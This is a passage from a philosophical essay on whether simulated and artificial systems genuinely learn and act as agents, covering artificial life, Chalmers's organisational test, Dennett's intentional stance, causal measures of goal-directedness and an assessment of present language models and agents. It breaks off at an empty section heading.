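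An engineer could also connect a simulated storm to sprinklers, and it would wet the lawn. But a storm has to contain water, which would come from the sprinklers. The gate supplies the movement that sorts the tomatoes, but the network determines how that movement depends on past experience, and a learned skill consists in that dependence.

### Can a program be alive?

Researchers had a similar dispute about life in the late 1980s. Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life in 1987, held that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. On his view, if components in a computer played the roles that molecules play in a cell, the resulting process would be genuinely alive.

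One of Langton's examples was a program by Craig Reynolds in which simulated birds, called boids, follow three rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The program has no rule for forming a flock, yet the boids form one and stream around obstacles. Langton granted that boids are not birds, but he considered their flocking as real as that of geese or starlings.

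Howard Pattee, a physicist who worked on theoretical biology, replied in a 1989 paper that simulations and realisations are different kinds of thing. A simulation uses symbols to stand for something else, while a realisation is a material object that performs the function. Making a simulation more accurate therefore doesn't bring it any closer to being a realisation. For example, even a perfect simulation of an airliner doesn't fly, but a paper plane does, although it looks little like an airliner.

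Pattee added that we need a theory of life to determine which functions a realisation must perform. He emphasised measurement, in which an organism turns a physical event, such as a sugar molecule binding to a receptor, into a signal it can use. In a simulation, the programmer has already decided which events exist and which symbols stand for them. In a later paper, *The Physics of Symbols*, he complained that Langton and others modelled life while disregarding elementary physical laws.

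Thomas Ray's program Tierra, from the early 1990s, is a harder case. It contained short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Bedau reports that such software seems genuinely alive to some researchers, while others ridicule the idea. The copying was real, because each copy took up real memory, but the programs did nothing to obtain the electricity they ran on. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found no convincing example of a living system in software, and no hard argument that there couldn't be one. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, called the belief that life is computation a matter of faith.

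### Chalmers's test

Langton's remark about boids suggests that we should ask about one property at a time. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives a test for doing so. A system's causal organisation is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. If a property depends only on this pattern, a simulation that reproduces the pattern has the property too.

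Flying fails the test because an aircraft on the ground can have the same causal organisation as one in the air. Digestion also fails, because if someone gradually replaced a stomach's parts with pieces of metal that affected each other in the same pattern, it would at some point stop breaking down food. Chalmers argues that most mental properties pass, and he lists learning among those that we define by their causal role.

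The simulation must actually have the organisation, however. Chalmers requires that, for every rule by which one state and input lead to another state, the physical system would make that change if the state and input occurred, even if they never do. Going through the right states in the right order is not enough. A film of a chess game shows the right moves in the right order, but it would show the same moves whatever an opponent did, so it isn't playing chess.

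Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it, just as it cannot implement a comet's, because nothing in the computer orbits anything. But the comparison may only show that comets need mass and motion, which nobody thinks a pattern can supply. Harnad is mainly concerned with feeling, and he may be right that feeling needs something comparable, but learning doesn't require feeling.

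### What survives simulation

*Storing information* passes the test. The self-exciting neuron described earlier stays highly active after a brief signal. When a computer simulates this neuron, the computer's memory circuits hold a number near 10, instead of the number near 0 they would have held without the signal. The circuits therefore carry a physical trace of what happened. But the trace in a simulation can be about something different from the trace in a real animal. The simulated sea slug learned which of two simulated smells went with simulated food, but it learned nothing about real food. Chalmers allows for this by making an exception for knowledge, which depends partly on the environment.

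A simulated system can also really *generalise*. Pandey and colleagues trained a simulated transistor circuit, which learned to identify real handwritten digits. Most artificial neural networks are simulated in the same sense, since their units exist only as numbers that a chip calculates. If simulated generalising were not real, moving such a network to hardware with physical units could make it start to generalise, even if none of its answers changed.

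The result for *pursuing a goal* is mixed. A chess program can really pursue checkmate, because the rules define checkmate without reference to what the pieces are made of. A simulated cheetah can hold its course and turn when a simulated gazelle turns, so it has the persistence and plasticity that Fulda looks for, but it can never obtain meat. Whether the goal is the cheetah's own depends on the account of agency. For Dretske and Butlin, it depends on how the system learned. A copy of a system's present organisation doesn't have the original's past, as the case of Swampman showed, but a simulated cheetah that learned to hunt by trial and error has its own history of learning. If a system's own goals come from keeping itself in existence, the answer depends on whether a simulation can keep itself in existence.

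A simulated cell doesn't really metabolise. A real cell uses energy and matter from its surroundings to rebuild itself, whereas a simulated cell's energy store is a number, and the computer draws power from the mains whether that number is 40 or 0. The simulated cell may reproduce the loop in which a cell's parts maintain one another, so that deleting its membrane stops its reactions. But the loop doesn't include the chips that run it, which last just as long if the simulated cell dies. If the pattern of the loop is enough for a system to have norms, a simulated cell could have them. Jaeger, who denies that algorithms can be agents, requires the loop to include the matter the system is made of. A simulated bacterium could therefore really learn even though it doesn't metabolise.

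### Learners and displays

People also say "mere simulation" when they mean that something only looks like learning. Suppose two programs each show a rat on a screen, pressing a lever more and more often. The first program stores a strength for pressing the lever, which rises when a press brings a simulated pellet and falls when it doesn't. The second is an animation. On trial n, its rat presses with a probability that depends only on n:

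p(press) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

This gives 10% at the start, about 68% after 20 trials and about 93% after 50, which makes a convincing learning curve. The first program models a learner and, if Chalmers is right, is one. The second is scripted, like the cup-stacking robot, so the pellets can't change it.

As long as pellets keep coming, the rat that learns and the animated rat may look the same. An experimenter can expose the animation by changing the contingencies, for example by stopping the pellets. The rat that learns will gradually press less, while the animated one keeps pressing more. The change has to come without warning, because an animator who knew about it could draw a suitable decline. The experimenter should also choose it from several possibilities, in case the animator has prepared for the obvious one. If there are eight levers and the experimenter picks a new one to pay out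 at random, an animation that can't register the pellets has a one in eight chance of settling on it. The chance of doing so five times in a row is 1 in 32,768. An animator could beat this test by making the rat's choices depend on which lever had paid out, but the rat would then be a learner.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imitation that would pass even this test. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person but, in Block's view, would have the intelligence of a toaster. A similar table could specify which lever to press after every possible history of pellets. A machine using it would respond perfectly to unannounced changes because the table would already include them.

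By a purely behavioural definition this machine learns, since it keeps track of its past trials and presses differently because of them. We have to change its internals to see what it lacks. Altering one entry in the table changes the machine's response to only one exact history, whereas altering one lever's strength in the learning program changes that program's responses after many histories. The machine stores its past but doesn't generalise from it. Somebody had to work out the right response to each history in advance, perhaps by running a real learner through all of them, in which case the table records that learner's responses.

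The table is easier to rule out in practice because it would have to be so large. Each trial either brings a pellet or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible histories of n trials. That is about a trillion for 40 trials and about 10⁶⁰ for 200, more than the number of atoms in the Sun. The learning program needs only eight numbers, one for each lever. If a program with an ordinary amount of memory can handle hundreds of trials and changes that nobody planned, it isn't using a complete table.

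### Does a learner need something at stake?

In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) agrees with Chalmers that the material a system is made of doesn't matter. Page claims that every adaptive system performs six basic computations: it regulates its effort, selects which inputs to process, evaluates them as good or bad (Valence), keeps track of its position, distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and adjusts to experience (Attune, which is roughly learning). Page thinks a machine could perform all six, but that a machine with nothing at stake can at best simulate them.

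A machine has something at stake only if it will stop functioning unless it actively maintains the conditions it depends on. A thermostat has nothing at stake in this sense, because it can keep working whether or not the room reaches the set temperature.

Page selects the six computations partly because adaptive systems can't persist without them, then contrasts machines that need the computations with machines that merely simulate them. But a machine can really perform a computation it doesn't need. Someone who has fallen off a ship has to swim and someone in a hotel pool doesn't, yet both are swimming. Page also holds that performing the computation is enough, without the material self-production that Maturana and Varela described. That makes learning more like addition, since any system that carries out addition is really adding.

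Page's definitions support a better argument. Page defines Valence as evaluating things by how they affect the system's own persistence, so a system with nothing at stake can't have it. Page also claims that the six computations work only as a set, and that a system without Valence doesn't select inputs at all, even poorly. If the same is true of learning, a machine with nothing at stake can't learn.

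The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that the six are inseparable, which Page offers as an untested prediction. That claim is hard to reconcile with another part of the theory, which treats the six as distinct because each can fail without the others. If a system can lose Valence and still learn, then a machine without Valence might learn too. Page could reply that it would learn less well, but it would still be learning. The network of resistors that Dillavou and colleagues built had nothing at stake, and it learned to classify irises it had not been trained on.

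Page also suggests how to tell whether a machine performs one of these computations or only mimics it. The machine should work from its own internal state, generalise beyond its training data and depend on the conditions that keep it in existence. The animated rat would fail the first two requirements. The third assumes that a system can learn only if it has something at stake.

### The dish that grew an ear

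Even if simulated learning is real, a simulation may limit what a system can learn about. In the late 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a device that could go beyond the senses its designer had given it. As Bird and Di Paolo (2008) describe in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited electric current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed. Iron conducts better than the solution, so a thread carried more current and grew further, while threads without current dissolved. If Pask changed the pattern of current and later restored it, the threads tended to grow back into their earlier shape.

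One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his colleague Stafford Beer tried to get the dish to respond to sound, although they had put nothing in it to detect sound. They lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the traffic in Baker Street and rewarded the dish with extra current, which let more threads grow but did not specify where. At dawn Pask announced, "It's growing an ear." In later experiments he trained a dish to distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz tone, which took about half a day according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). Other dishes became sensitive to magnetism or acidity.

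The account of that night comes from Beer, who could no longer remember exactly how they delivered the reward. A useful control would have been a second dish that received the same extra current at times unrelated to the sound. Pask and Beer also decided that the system should respond to sound, but they didn't design the structure that detected it.

A program that learns to classify things can only make distinctions that its sensors pass on (Cariani, 1998). If a black-and-white camera produces the same image for a red apple and a green one, no amount of training will let a program tell them apart from that image, and someone has to fit a colour sensor. Cariani therefore distinguishes learning within given categories from learning new ones, and says that a device which builds its own sensors gains "epistemic autonomy" from its designer. Bird and colleagues compare learning within given categories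 to forming new words from a fixed alphabet, and learning new categories to adding letters.

They also describe a more recent device with a sensor that nobody designed. Layzell used artificial evolution to find circuits that would oscillate at a chosen frequency, testing each one on a physical board of transistors and switches. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they used the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. A simulation would have included those signals only if the programmer had thought to add them. Likewise, a simulated version of Pask's dish would have responded to the traffic only if its equations covered vibration. This is a practical consequence of Pattee's point about measurement.

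*Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that a machine's engineering settles what counts as a relevant input, even if the machine can add or remove some of its own components. But the limit Cariani describes applies only to information that never reaches the machine. A network can form a detector for pandas' ears from the pixels it receives, although nobody listed ears as a feature. Cariani thinks brains do something similar, forming new groups of neurons that pick out patterns already present in sensory signals. Bird and colleagues leave open whether a purely computational process can create new basic elements in this way.

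People don't grow new sense organs during their lives either. They detect radiation with a Geiger counter, which turns it into audible clicks, and Cariani counts such instruments as extending the senses. A program that controlled a robot could also plug a Geiger counter into a socket the robot already had.

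## Is agency in the system or in our description of it?

People say a chess program wants to protect its queen, and this way of talking helps them predict its next move. On one influential view, having beliefs and goals is just being predictable in this way. That view seems to conflict with the naturalistic constraint, which requires agency to belong to the system and not only to an observer's interpretation of it.

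### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need physics to predict what it will do if filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

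Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it has them. By the same reasoning, a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. This strategy works for people and most other mammals, and to some extent for clams and thermostats. An electrician even used it to explain how to protect Dennett's water pump from lightning, saying that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

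This seems to make too many things agents. Stich says in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett raises the problem himself with a lectern. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, which is what it does. His answer is that the lectern doesn't qualify because we already knew that it would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to fit.

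But this answer depends on what the predictor already knows, which varies between predictors. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning wants. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and who would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. If agency depends on what is useful to the predictor, we would be agents to each other but not to the Martians.

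### Are the patterns real?

Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. If the Martians see only the movements, they don't see what these cases have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is a matter of fact.

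In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with nine mistakes, we can instead send that rule and the positions of the mistakes. Each position takes 10 bits, so the mistakes take 90 bits, and the rule is short. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

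One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells so that they played chess. An observer could calculate the next move by applying the rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times, or predict it by asking what a good player would do. The second method is much faster but riskier, since the program may play badly.

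This shows that patterns of agency can be real, but so can patterns without goals, such as striped dots. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* even defends the view that all patterns in data are evidence of structure in the world, in which case being real would not distinguish patterns of agency from any others.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett adds the condition that a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism is likely to cover all of these cases and no others, so the goal of getting food unifies behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. In a simple thermostat, the bending strip covers every case in which we might say that the thermostat wants warmth, so the goal adds nothing.

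Dennett prefers to treat the difference as one of degree. The same thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little makes its states about temperature. It would suit fewer other jobs with each ability engineers added, such as seeing people shiver, buying fuel and checking the weather stripping. Eventually we could hardly interpret its states as being about anything but heat.

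### The mouse, the ice and the rock

All these tests look at what a system actually does, but a system can do the right thing by accident. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as a plug made for it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects.

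In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The arrows in the causal graph show what directly affects what:

mouse's choice → mouse's position → getting the cheese

Kenton and colleagues then add a variable for the mechanism behind each of these three: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the likely location of the cheese. If the mouse is an agent, the graph has two further arrows:

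slipperiness of the ice → mouse's policy

likely location of the cheese → mouse's policy

To find out whether these arrows exist, an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and sees whether the policy changes. If the mouse goes right under the original conditions, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The other cases work in the same way:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
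|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter repeats each set-up until the mouse has had time to learn it. If the mouse went the wrong way after a single secret change, that would show only that it didn't know about the change.

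The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

For the rock, the graph is shorter:

size of the rock → flow of water

If someone widens the pipe, only a larger rock will block it. But the rock stays the same size however often the experimenter repeats the trial, so the pipe's width has no effect on whatever determines the rock's size. A plumber who knew about the wider pipe would make a bigger plug.

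Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a causal model, assuming that agents choose optimally and that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. The proof therefore shows that the procedure fits the definition, but not that everything that adapts in this way deserves to be called an agent.

### The device or its maker?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

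Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning. If the effects of a system's actions change after engineers have frozen it, it usually carries on as before, but retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. Butlin, by contrast, counts a frozen learner as an agent because of how it came to act as it does.

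The process that adapts a system need not be a person, since a training program adapts a policy automatically. The important question is whether that process lies inside the system we are asking about. A mouse has its own capacity to learn, while a thermostat depends on designers outside it. A system with fixed weights can still pass the test on its own. The evolved feeding circuit described earlier does, because it changes what it eats when the edible food changes.

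### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this method depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. It identifies an agent in one diagram of the mouse's situation but not in another that represents essentially the same facts. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas they return to the idea that goals are useful for prediction and use it to measure goal-directedness numerically.

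In their version, the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Suppose that the mouse is after the cheese. For each possible rate of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse.
2. Choose the rate that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is 80%, so the prediction is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
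3. Score this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and subtract the score of a coin toss.

goal-directedness = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

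MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, where wind sometimes blew it off course. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have reached the larger goal anyway. When the algorithm instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its route better.

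The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the modeller considers. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for getting cheese but 0.69 for going left. Anything that behaves predictably gets a perfect score if its own actions count as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

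The rock example shows another weakness of the measure. Suppose rocks come in 16 sizes and only one size blocks a particular pipe. If a modeller treats size as the rock's choice, a rock of the right size gets the maximum score, ln 16 (about 2.8). If we try the same rock on 16 pipes that each need a different size, it blocks only one, no better than chance, so it scores 0. A real goal should still predict behaviour after circumstances change, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with changes like those in *Discovering Agents*, but they have not yet done so.

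### Does every answer depend on a frame?

Both methods require someone to choose what to include in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no account of agency can avoid such choices. They start from four properties, based largely on the 2009 conditions for agency, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before attributing any of them:

- *A boundary.* When someone explores with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. An engineer could likewise draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
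- *Being the source of its actions.* Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller included.
- *A goal.* We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour at all, since nothing the system does could earn less than the maximum.
- *Adaptivity.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the policy does.

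Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and conclude, without formal proof, that a system is an agent only relative to one. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, though they mention predictive power as a possibility.

An answer can depend on a frame of reference without the answer, or the choice of frame, being arbitrary. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Once we specify the frame, the passenger's speed is a matter of fact, and observers in both frames agree on whether the passenger has walked into a door.

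Drawing the boundary works in a similar way. "The thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat and its designers together are an agent" can both be true, because they are about different systems. Abel and colleagues accept that choosing a boundary may be a special case, and base their argument on all four properties.

The choice of variables affects what looks like a decision or a goal, but some choices are better than others. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision aimed at accuracy. Without the blueprint, the thermometer looks like the decision, and without accuracy, it looks like the goal. These answers don't conflict, because the fullest model explains why the other two look as they do, and leaving the designer's decisions out of a model doesn't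 show that there were none.

We can compare rival descriptions of a system's goals by how well they predict its behavior. A reward of zero fits everything a mouse might do, so it predicts nothing, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it a score of 0. The goal of getting cheese makes a prediction that could have failed. The problem with "adaptivity" seems to be that the word is ambiguous. It can mean responding differently to different inputs or changing one's response to the same input. A system can have one of these properties without the other, whatever an observer calls them.

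We still have some freedom in how we describe a system. Our description determines which question we are asking, and sometimes more than one answer is good, though which answers are bad depends on the system. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both make money, and there may be no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. Similarly, two observers might explain a cat's behaviour by different goals and predict it about equally well. But someone who bets on a pattern that isn't there will do no better than chance.

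### A system's own description of itself

Observers would have less choice in how to describe a system if the system singled out one description of itself. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, propose that agents do this. A bacterium contains an enormous number of molecules, but the concentration of one signalling protein controls how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, turn. In effect, the cell summarises its detailed state in a single quantity and uses that quantity to control its parts. Horibe and Suzuki call the summarising internal coarse-graining and the control downward causation, by which they mean a constraint on the parts, not a new physical force.

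If X is the detailed state and V the system's own summary of it, their model is roughly:

V now = summary of X now

V expected = F(V now)

internal gap = difference between V expected and V when the time comes

F stands for the system's own dynamics, which carry an expectation about what comes next. When *E. coli* gets warmer, for instance, it turns down its genes for using oxygen before the oxygen runs out, because warming and oxygen loss usually go together. A gap between this expectation and what happens can trigger a correction. There is also an external gap between F and an observer's model of the system. Horibe and Suzuki require an agent to have this loop of summary and control, and to generate its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer.

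The work is conceptual, with no simulation or new data. Its results are verdicts on particular systems:

| System | Summarises its own state? | Does the summary control the parts? | Self-generated gap? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Network that only compresses data | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
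| Language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, maximally |

The idea of a system's own summary is useful because experimenters can test it. If they change the concentration of the signalling protein, the flagella turn differently. An observer could calculate the average distance between all the molecules in the cell, but nothing in the cell responds to that number itself. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the mathematical measures they recommend for finding such summaries are still external evaluations. That seems less of a problem than it sounds, since the quantity controls the cell whether or not an observer discovers it.

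The verdicts are harder to defend. A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with weights on spinning arms, which rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Horibe and Suzuki deny that it summarises anything, because the parts are directly connected. But the angle of the arms is a single number that reflects the speed of the whole engine and controls the valve. If the bacterium's protein counts as a summary and this angle doesn't, Horibe and Suzuki need a criterion that separates the two, or the verdict again depends on the observer's choice.

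The external gap doesn't separate agents from other systems either. A bacterium would still be an agent if biologists built a perfect model of it, and Horibe and Suzuki agree that even then, what matters is how the system's dynamics arose. Language models pass their first two tests but fail because people trained them to meet an external objective, whereas a bacterium qualifies because its organisation is supposed to be its own. Yet much of the reorganisation they cite in response to lasting changes in surroundings takes place over generations. *E. coli* evolved a weaker link between warmth and low oxygen after experimenters reversed the usual relation between them, and a line of fruit flies kept in the dark for 1,400 generations acquired damaging mutations in its light-detecting genes. No single bacterium or fly made these changes to itself. Horibe and Suzuki therefore treat evolution as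 part of an organism's own activity but training as something done to a network from outside, and a system's summary of itself cannot justify that difference.

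## Do present AI systems learn and act in these senses?

Most AI systems people talk to in late 2026 contain a language model, but they differ in how the model learned and in what surrounds it. A text predictor has learned only to continue text. A reinforcement-trained model has also received rewards for its answers. A long-running agent is a program that repeatedly calls such a model, gives it tools like a web browser, and stores notes for the model to read later.

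### Three systems

A text predictor learns through the small corrections to its weights described earlier. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of the words "Elephants don't play", which an untrained network may continue with "purple" and a trained one with "chess". Experience has made a lasting change to the network and improved its predictions, so the network has learned.

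During training, a text predictor's guesses don't affect what it reads next, because engineers continue with the real text whatever the network guessed. Keshet (2026) explains this method, called teacher forcing, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Butlin's criterion therefore excludes the text predictor, as it does the image classifier AlexNet. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, holds that we can best predict a large model's behaviour by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But a system with that goal could reach it most easily by writing predictable text, such as one word repeated forever. Training never rewarded the network for doing this, so prediction seems to be its function rather than a goal it pursues.

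Chatbots have had further training in which the model writes whole answers and receives rewards for them. The rewards may come from people's ratings or from a second model that has learned to judge answers. Barandiaran and Almendros credit the success of DeepSeek-R1 to a method in which the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training favours those that score better than the rest. Suppose the model writes four solutions, and only the one that begins by listing the known quantities reaches the right answer. Training then makes the model more likely to list them first, although that step received no reward by itself. Opening the door gained value for the charger-seeking robot in the same way, so this training plausibly meets Butlin's criterion. A model that receives rewards only for single short replies is a weaker case, because its task resembles choosing among slot machines.

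According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), a long-running agent can receive a high-level goal in text, then plan and act to accomplish it. Its files give it lasting memory, which the model alone lacks. An experimenter could test whether the files hold what the agent has learned by swapping them between two copies that have worked for different clients. If each copy then behaves as the other did before the swap, the learning was in the files.

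| Test | Text predictor | Reinforcement-trained model | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has experience lastingly changed it? | Yes, in training | Yes, in training | Yes, in training and through its files |
| Can it learn while in use? | Within a prompt | Within a prompt | Across many sessions |
| Did the later consequences of its outputs shape it? | No | Yes, if rewards depended on a series of steps | Only if its model had such training |
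| Can it start without a prompt from a person? | No | No | Yes, if its program includes a timer |
| Can it affect the world without a person's help? | No | No | Yes, through its tools |
| Does its own activity keep it in existence? | No | No | No |

All three systems learn, but the results for agency are mixed. Even the OpenLife agents, which had to pay for their own computing, survived only because researchers supported them.

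### A library that talks

The 2009 definition of agency, which Barandiaran helped write, requires a system to be an individual, to have a norm of its own, and to be an active source of its interactions (interactional asymmetry). He and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents in this sense.

Models fail the individuality condition because they neither produce nor maintain themselves. The chips work the same way whether they run the model, another program or nothing. The individual is also hard to identify, since the text passing through, the weights and the hardware are all candidates.

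Models fail the normativity condition because their loss function and rewards come from outside, and nothing happens to a model that does badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This evidence is now dated, since they also report that developers build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But a model that corrects itself need not have a standard of its own, just as a proofreader can apply a publisher's rules without agreeing with them.

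Language models only partly fail the test of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which then moves towards an answer like a ball rolling down a slope. However, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so the model helps shape the conditions that determine what it writes next. Memory and tools increase this effect.

Barandiaran and Almendros are equally dissatisfied with calling models "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that merely recombine words by probability. They propose "interlocutor automaton" instead. They call a model an automaton because it can carry out long tasks without help but cannot set its own norms. They call it an interlocutor because it converses with its users and mediates between them and the written culture it was trained on, like a library that talks.

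A language model can be useful without having purposes because it learns from text written by people who have them. People who write recipes want the dish to succeed, so they put the instructions in an order that serves this purpose. A model that has learned from recipes reproduces the order, which makes its output "purpose-structured". Later training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable, which makes it "purpose-bounded". When people write with a model that completes their sentences, its suggestions can also become part of how they form their intentions. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, and the person is still the agent.

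The main weakness of their case is that the three conditions are not independent. On their account, a system's norms arise from the process by which it produces itself, so anything that fails the first condition also fails the second. Someone who thinks a history of learning can supply norms will not accept that account.

Barandiaran and Almendros also allow a web of habits to make an individual without any metabolism, so their own theory leaves room for artificial agents. Suppose a long-running agent keeps a description of itself in a file, acts on it, and revises it in light of what it did. This loop somewhat resembles a habit that strengthens with use, but the file won't fade if nobody acts on it, as an unused habit does. Engineers could make unused entries in the file fade too, and it would then be harder to say what the agent lacked. Barandiaran and Almendros don't rule out that digital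 systems will develop new forms of agency.

### Agency in five dimensions

Dung avoids a single verdict by rating systems on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is minimal if attributing goals helps to predict the system. It is high if the system represents outcomes and their value separately and chooses by combining the two.
- *Autonomy* is minimal if the system can start its own activity, and high if it also relies more on learning than on what its designer supplied.
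- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with the length of the plans.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, then endorse or revise them, is enough for it.

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very low on efficacy and high on everything else. A robot vacuum cleaner might score higher on efficacy but lower on the other dimensions, so neither would have more agency overall. Dung judges that language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy. A long-running agent gains some of both, even though its model may not have changed.

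The best objection to the account is that this gain is so easy to produce. A programmer can add a timer that wakes a model every hour, and the combined system then starts its own activity. It seems odd that a few lines of code should bring a system so much closer to agency when its goals still come from whoever wrote the prompt. The five dimensions cover what a system can do about its goals, but barely cover whose goals they are. Dung would answer that an account that excluded every machine from the start could not describe the differences between them. That is a good reason to keep the profile, but it doesn't settle whose goals the system is pursuing.

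### Aims that nobody designed

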